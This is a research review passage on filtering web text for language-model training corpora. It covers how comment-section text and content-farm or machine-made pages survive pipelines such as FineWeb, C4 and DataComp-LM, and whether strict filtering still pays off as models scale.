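Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in comment sections reaches a training corpus. They replaced comments in archived copies of web pages with slanted ones and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for the Dolma 3 corpus. Their estimate is

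$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013, \text{ or } 0.13\%.$$

The team detected a comment section on 3.4% of crawled pages, a figure that doesn't measure filtering. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules about form and addresses then kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained, so 5.5% passed all the filters.

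The 5.5% pass rate overstates how well the filters protect against slanted English text, because the language checks removed more than half of the pages that reached them. Without those checks, the product of the filters' pass rates would be about 14%. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from 5.5%. A filter that scores a whole page is unlikely to react to a few dozen words near the bottom.

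Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested pages that were bad throughout. They reproduced the FineWeb, C4 and DataComp-LM pipelines and ran several kinds of machine-made text through them. Some was incoherent text that a simple program had built from word frequencies. Other documents read like ordinary technical writing, but three researchers checked 158 of them and found at least one error in 69.6%.

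The table shows the share of documents that survived each pipeline.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made titles and links without an article | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Incoherent text modeled on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Incoherent text modeled on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Fluent text, often with errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
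| Pages from FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The pipelines removed most of the incoherent text, but C4's pipeline kept half of the fluent text. Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If C4's pipeline removed all the non-English pages, it kept about 54% of the English ones, so it kept the fluent text at nearly the same rate as ordinary English web pages.

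FineWeb's pipeline removed all but 13.0% of the fluent technical text, but mostly for the wrong reason. Most of the removed text failed the Gopher rule that at least 80% of words must contain a letter. Technical writing is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed even more of the real documentation. Leafwise Daily's articles contain little except ordinary words, so the pipeline would probably keep a larger share of them.

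DataComp-LM's pipeline also rejected almost all the genuine pages, so its low figures aren't evidence that it recognizes errors either. When Zhang and colleagues ran its classifier alone, 42.6% of the fluent text scored above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. FineWeb-Edu's scorer gave the fluent text an average of 1.21 and FineWeb's pages an average of 1.14. The difference is small, and both averages are far below the cutoff of 3, but the fluent text is full of errors and should have scored lower if the scorer could detect them.

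A filter that keeps predictable text wouldn't help remove the fluent text, which was easier to predict than real web text. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's pages.

In the clearest result, a pipeline for selecting training code kept 93.6% of machine-made programs and 95.0% of real ones from GitHub. Among the machine-made programs the researchers checked, filtering barely reduced the share with defects, from about 66.5% to 65.2%.

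Incoherent texts from one website were an exception. Common Crawl had archived 55 distinct documents of this kind from the site, of which 69.1% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% survived C4's. They passed every rule about form, and only duplicate removal and DataComp-LM's classifier rejected any of them. One small site is too little evidence to judge how common such failures are, but it shows that incoherent text can pass when its layout resembles a normal article.

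Zhang's team also searched for incoherent pages in the published FineWeb corpus. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from another site in two snapshots, and the team found one of them among the corpus's 443 million documents from those snapshots. In their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% of the archived pages from that site had survived. At that rate, about one of the 36 pages would survive. A single page can't confirm the rate, but it shows that the published corpus contains this kind of text.

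The team asked six language models to find the errors, using the same instructions as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human checkers was 0.92. A dataset builder who removed every document that one of these models flagged would therefore discard many documents without errors and keep many with them.

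### Good pages that the rules remove

FineWeb's pipeline removes almost all technical documentation, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar result. The company Reflection applied the standard Gopher-style rules to web pages on mathematics, code and science that it had already selected for training Beam, its large open model. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, which is 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's training data.

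The developers chose these pages with their own classifiers and language-model judges, so some of the text may be worse than they believed. But equations and programs break filter rules about letters, punctuation and line length even when they are correct, and the tests on real documentation also suggest that these rules remove good text.

Beam's developers therefore sorted pages by subject before filtering them. Small classifiers checked each page for mathematics first, then code, then other science and engineering, and the remaining pages went into English and non-English groups. Each group got its own rules. To compare possible rules, the developers had a language model score a sample of documents from 0 to 4, then calculated each rule's efficiency:

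$$e = \frac{\text{average score of kept text} - \text{average score of all text}}{\text{share of tokens removed}}.$$

If a rule removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.2, its efficiency is 0.2/0.2, or 1. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of 0. The developers also read examples of what each promising rule would remove, which helps them avoid rules that raise the score by discarding an unusual but useful kind of page.

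| Subject | Tokens removed by rules | Tokens then removed by the classifier step | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.1% | None | 0.3 trillion |
| Code | 17.9% | 52.2% | 0.5 trillion |
| Other science and engineering | 15.4% | 32.1% | 2.3 trillion |
| Other English text | 68.3% | 55.0% | 6.7 trillion |

Sorting by subject protects technical pages but does little to remove content farms' articles. The Leafwise article would go into the general English group and again be filtered by rules about form. A farm that writes about chemistry might even benefit, since its articles could be put in a group where the rules remove much less text.

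Learned classifiers can also reject good pages. Beam's developers tested the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects, hand-picked to expose failures. DataComp-LM's classifier scored a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The hand-picked set was meant to be hard, but the results on an ordinary sample of web pages were only 60% and 66%. Beam's own classifier reached 95% on that sample, though the comparison favors it because a language-model judge supplied both its training labels and the test labels. The comparison still shows that builders define quality differently enough that one would discard pages another would keep.

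A careful page can also score low because its topic is everyday rather than academic. Education and history make up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, entertainment and travel make up a smaller share. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz likewise found that scores varied widely between subjects.

### Judging whole sites

A fluent page contains little evidence for a filter to use, so a builder could judge the whole site instead. The DeGenTWeb method described earlier does this by running a machine-text detector on 15 pages per site. Rules about form are useful here because they can select pages that the detector can judge. The table shows how the method's errors changed as He and Govindan added each requirement.

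| Pages used to judge a site | Human-written sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any English page | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| At least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| Also passes Dolma's rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Also mostly unlike the site's other pages | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Most of the benefit of using several pages per site came from the first five, so a builder who accepted somewhat more errors could use fewer pages and judge smaller sites too. This would help because only a third of the sites with any suitable pages in the study's recent crawl data had at least 15 of them.

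The study by He and Govindan is strong evidence that judging whole sites works better than judging single pages, at least for text from models that the detector recognizes. They did not train a language model on the remaining sites, so the study doesn't show how much the filter would improve a model's knowledge. This kind of filter would also keep any content farm whose articles are written by people.

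### Choosing sources in advance

A builder can start with a list of acceptable sites instead of looking for bad ones. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-2 in 2019, using only web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. Such a score can show that a few people found a page interesting, but a farm owner with several accounts can also produce it.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of only openly licensed and public domain text. Its builders chose sources by legal status, not accuracy, and still had to clean the text. They removed repetitive text and duplicates, and ran a classifier like DataComp-LM's on the web pages, with a very low cutoff so that it removed only the noisiest text. An open license doesn't make a page reliable, since the owner of Leafwise Daily could add one to every article.

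Keeping only the most linked-to domains would roughly halve the share of machine-written text, but it would also discard nearly all of the usable pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that those domains hold only 2.7% of the usable pages in the August 2026 snapshot.

SYNTH, the synthetic corpus built from Wikipedia, shows the effects of using very few sources. *It's All Training* reports that models trained on it were unusually precise about facts, but did much worse than similar models on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The choice of Wikipedia can't explain all of the precision, because about a fifth of the generated questions also taught the models to refuse, correct or hedge, which makes a model less likely to state something false.

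A source list probably works well for subjects with a few authoritative publishers, such as drug doses or tax rules. It works less well for obscure houseplants, because the best advice may be on a hobbyist's page that no list includes.

### Using only old snapshots

A builder could also avoid almost all text written by language models by using only snapshots from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with such text grew by 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. This approach requires no detector, and a publisher can't add a backdated page to an existing snapshot.

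There is very strong evidence that this removes machine-written text, but it can still leave farms in the data. Link farms, scraped copies and content farms such as Demand Media's were common long before 2022. Snake plant advice from those years can also be wrong.

A corpus with an early cutoff also lacks everything people have written since, including corrections to older pages. Despite this loss, DataComp-LM left out data from 2023 onward to keep large amounts of model-generated text out of its raw pool. The pool's size shows that a large corpus is possible with such a cutoff, but not how much the cutoff itself improves a model.

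The cutoff can vary by subject. The right way to water a snake plant hasn't changed since 2021, so a builder could take houseplant pages from old snapshots and use newer ones, with stricter checks, only for subjects such as medicine and law. This would need a reliable way to sort pages by subject, which Beam's developers have already used on 97 billion documents. The builder would lose some good recent gardening pages, but the old snapshots should contain plenty of text on most stable subjects.

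## Does filtering still pay as models grow?

Old snapshots and strict filters leave less text to train on, while larger models need more. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. The filtered corpus from the DataComp-LM project has only 3.8 trillion. A developer could train on it about five times, loosen the filter or stop filtering.

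Experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters favor strict filtering. A 2026 study from Stanford University concludes that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter at all. Both findings can be right, because the experiments that favor filtering fix the amount of computation, while the Stanford study increases it until the models stop improving or the budget runs out.

### What strict filters gain

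Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. RefinedWeb, in the first row, was filtered only by duplicate removal and rules about form. The other rows apply DataComp-LM's quality classifier, with different cutoffs, to the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb.

| Training text | Score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | Not reported |
| Top 20% by classifier score | 38.7 | 24.2 |
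| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |

Each stricter cutoff gave a better model. The examples used to train the classifier mattered just as much. When the team used Wikipedia for the examples of good text, a model trained on the top-ranked tenth of the data scored only 35.7, below one trained on RefinedWeb.

FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7 at the same model size and token count, also above RefinedWeb, though the two corpora differ in more than the educational filter. With 276 billion training tokens, it reached 41.9 on the same measure and 37.3 on MMLU. The finished DataComp-LM corpus, with the same amount of training, reached 48.9 on that measure and 50.8 on MMLU. Builders now use classifiers widely because of gains this large.

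Newer work supports the same conclusion. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, and filtered text clearly beat a random selection on eight tasks. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) shows that a finer filter can also find useful text among pages that a coarse one ranks low. The finer filter kept about a tenth of a middle tier of web pages, and models trained on this text had 13.7% lower loss on two coding tests than models trained on the whole top tier. The tests covered math and code, so they are weak evidence about web pages on topics such as houseplants.

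The DataComp-LM experiments have two limitations. They compare strict filters with loose ones but never with raw text, and the pool of raw text was larger for larger models. The largest model in the table had a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens. The full pipeline keeps about 1.6% of a pool, which in this case is about 124 billion tokens. That is nearly enough to train the model without repeating any text, so strict filtering rarely led to training on the same text more than once.

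### The no-filter result

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run as

$$C = 6MN,$$

where M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models above took 6 × 6.9 billion × 138 billion, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.

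In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which text gives the best model regardless of C. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's raw pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model they tuned the number of training steps and the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and makes it harder for the model to memorize repeated text. They compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of it.

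| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English-language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| Full DataComp-LM pipeline | 2.1% |

The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do as well on raw text as on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on raw text than on any of the five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. Results on three easy question-answering benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

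The choice of test data favored the filters, which makes the result more striking. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic English texts, all of which are closer to filtered text than to the raw crawl. More than 70% of the raw tokens would have failed the English filter.

The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, far too few for a model with a billion parameters, so the team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pipeline. Raw text still gave better results, but even 100 million tokens is very little for a model of that size. The experiment shows what happens when good text has run out, which is what the team set out to study. It gives no reason to drop filters while good text is plentiful.

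### Random and shuffled junk

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the raw sample: made-up words of three to eight random letters, and additional web documents with the words in each shuffled. At the extreme, they added eight times as much shuffled text as original text, leaving only a ninth of the mixture intact.

Shuffled text and random strings both made small models worse. But shuffled text lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model once it had trained on about 11 billion tokens, except in the most extreme mixture, where loss was still falling when the run ended. Random strings mostly didn't help, but they did less harm to larger models.

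Shuffled documents still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn something from them. The team suggests that a large model also has room to handle junk separately from good text. A simplified version of this argument treats the model as a matrix of rank r, where r stands for capacity, and the data as several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The lowest possible error is then

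$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise},$$

where the σ's measure the strength of the ρ patterns in the data, strongest first. A model with r = 2 that faces patterns with squared strengths of 5, 3 and 1 has to give up the last one. With r = 3 it loses nothing, even if one of the patterns is junk. This fits the earlier finding that junk reduces how many facts a model of a given size can store.

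Other experiments with artificial noise had partly similar results. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found that noise raised loss by much less than its share of the text, but that it might still harm a model's performance on later tasks. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, also found that models were robust to moderate corruption, though cleaner text let a smaller model perform as well.

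These results apply only to junk that a model can recognize from the text. The benefit of shuffled text disappeared when the team looked only at the first token of each document, because a model can't tell that early whether the document is shuffled.

### How far away is the crossing?

The training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. With a one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, raw text no longer overtook filtered text on the largest sample. Larger models needed fewer passes for raw text to overtake filtered text.

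Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. Both methods give a crossing near 10³⁰ operations. The formula for C then gives the approximate size of each run.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes through the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
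| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The team estimates that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the crossing would take 2,000 times as much. The estimate is based on a 2025 source, and the gap has probably narrowed since. The team also cites a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is still a tenth of what the crossing requires.

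The projection is also uncertain, because the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. It compares raw text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's fairly loose rules, and only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The direction of the trend is well supported, but the exponent could easily be wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever computation is limited, which by their projection includes every training run so far on a crawl of this size.

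### Does the result apply to content farms?

The experiments contain almost nothing like Leafwise Daily. The raw pool ends before 2023, so it contains little text written by language models, and the added junk was recognizable within a few words. Mohri and colleagues expect a different outcome for false text that looks normal. They expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough pages contain that claim.

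They argue that such text is rare. For four subjects from the MMLU exam, they searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy the figures were 2.03 and 0.14, and in world religions 5.89 and 0.

These are exam subjects with unusual keywords, which content farms have little reason to cover. The same team's theory shows why the choice of subject matters. Let P be the share of relevant pages that give the right answer, and let q be the share of wrong pages a filter keeps divided by the share of right pages it keeps. After filtering, the share of right pages is

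$$\frac{P}{P+(1-P)q}.$$

A filter helps only if q is below 1, and it can't help much if P is already high. In medical genetics P is about 92%, so even a perfect filter would change little. In the earlier snake plant example, with four right pages and ten wrong ones, P is 29%. A filter that keeps 90% of the right pages and 45% of the wrong ones would raise P to 44%. Removing all nine copies instead raised it to 80%.

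Sampling kept this kind of harm out of the experiments. A random sample of 670 million tokens contains about one in every 360,000 documents from the full crawl, so two of a farm's ten copies would almost never appear in it together, while the full crawl contains all ten. Mohri and colleagues mention that duplicates are rarer in their samples. They don't expect this to change their general conclusions, but it could matter a great deal for content farms.

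More computation doesn't solve this problem, because a model that fits its training text better also more faithfully reproduces the errors that most of the text repeats. Quality classifiers don't solve it either if they pass right and wrong articles at the same rate, since q is then 1. The no-filter result is therefore good evidence about messy, foreign or garbled text, but very weak evidence about fluent text that is wrong.

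### Do benchmark gains mean better text?

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) raise another challenge, about what quality classifiers reward. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text selected by classifiers, each of which had learned from a different set of good examples. They always kept enough text to avoid repeats, so only the selection varied.

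Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on a science benchmark. If the classifiers worked by finding text similar to the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. For most of the sets, the models improved at first and then got worse as selection became stricter. For two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

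The explanation lies in what a classifier compares. An ideal one gives document x the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two p's are the document's probability among the good examples and on the ordinary web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web, while another makes up 0.1% and 0.01%. The first kind scores 0.67 and the second 0.91, although the first is 20 times as common among the good examples. The classifier prefers pages that are unlike the ordinary web.

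That preference can be useful. In another experiment, the team built a "good" corpus large enough to train on directly, then used it as the examples for a second classifier. A model trained on the corpus reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8%. Li and colleagues had seen something similar. When they replaced a third of their filtered corpus with Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources, the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources improved models trained on weaker web corpora.

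Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad text at scale. Their results are consistent with the benchmark gains but undermine the idea that a page the classifier scores highly is generally better. A classifier tuned to raise benchmark scores may discard knowledge that no benchmark tests, such as how to care for an obscure plant.

The choice of measure also matters for the no-filter result. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models with a billion parameters trained for 96 passes on text of low, medium or high quality. Better text raised benchmark scores, but medium-quality text gave the lowest loss. Mohri's team relied mainly on loss, and its models were too small for hard exams such as MMLU, where strict filters have produced some of their largest gains.

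### Loosening the filter or repeating good text

Developers can choose how strictly to filter. Leo Gao (2021) reported in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that very aggressive filtering could make a model worse on many tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) linked the right amount of filtering to the amount of computation used in training. They studied models that match images with captions. Keeping a filtered tenth of a pool of 128 million examples improved average accuracy by 7.5 points when the model trained on 128 million examples in total, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered example about 35 times, unfiltered data did better.

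Language models show the same tradeoff. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a limited amount of high-scoring text with ordinary web text. The top 1% held 26 million tokens, so a 30-billion-token run that drew a tenth of its text from them would repeat each one about 115 times. By that point, a broader selection from the top tenth gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. In the team's experiments with scarce languages and subjects, 15 to 20 repeats could be best, because the fresh text mixed in with the repeated text limits memorizing.

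Whether filtering still helps as models grow also depends on training settings. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes through a strict corpus could beat one pass through a much larger one, but only with higher weight decay. With 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score from 48.9 to 52.3. A single pass through ten times as much text, filtered just as strictly, scored 55.0, so repeating data was still worse than using new data. The team expects that when data is much scarcer than computation, a few passes through the looser corpus would work better.

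Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to predict the best mixture for larger ones. The table shows the formula's predictions for a source of 500 billion tokens, ranked by quality score.

| Model and training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | From the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 75.8% | 22.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
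| 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 54.8% | 44.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 39.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% | 0.4% |

The best mixture becomes less selective as models and training runs grow, which is what Mohri's team would expect. But even in the longest run, almost all the text comes from the top 40%, and the top 5% is repeated about 16 times. The formula can't be used to tell whether filtering eventually becomes useless, because Liu and colleagues excluded the lowest fifth of the text from the start.

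How much repetition larger models tolerate depends partly on whether they also train on more tokens. Sedova's team found that larger models overfit sooner, but in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), the best number of repeats for code, math, Wikipedia and medical text rose with model size when total training tokens rose in proportion. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit to repeated text faster than dense models. In its experiments, one pass through unfiltered text beat many passes through strictly filtered text, but a moderately strict filter was probably better than either.

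For a developer running out of good text, this evidence favors a looser filter and a moderate number of repeats over either extreme.

### What would settle the question?

Defenders of strict filtering should change their minds if raw text beats filtered text on hard benchmarks as well as loss, at a budget developers can afford, when the training on filtered text uses well-chosen weight decay and repeats. Mohri and colleagues should change theirs if filtered text keeps its lead as model size and training time both grow until increasing either no longer helps. A lead at one fixed budget wouldn't count against their view, because they already expect it.

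Either outcome would settle the question for content farms only if the test also measured whether the models learned false claims. Researchers could invent several hundred plants and write pages about each in the same style, some giving the right watering schedule and the rest all giving the same wrong one. They would add these pages to a raw sample from 2026, vary the share that is wrong, and train models of several sizes with and without filters.

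If larger models keep following the majority, a filter that separates right from wrong pages is useful at any budget. If they increasingly favor the right schedule, perhaps because they learn to recognize farm pages by other signs, the argument against filtering also applies to content farms. Krestnikov's math experiments suggest the first outcome, since even the larger models in them didn't overcome a consistent false rule.

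Such a test is affordable. Mohri's experiments took a little over 20,000 hours in total on Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The sample would have to keep or drop each group of near-duplicates as a whole, so that a farm's copies stay together as they do in the full crawl. Fang and colleagues did this in one of their comparisons.
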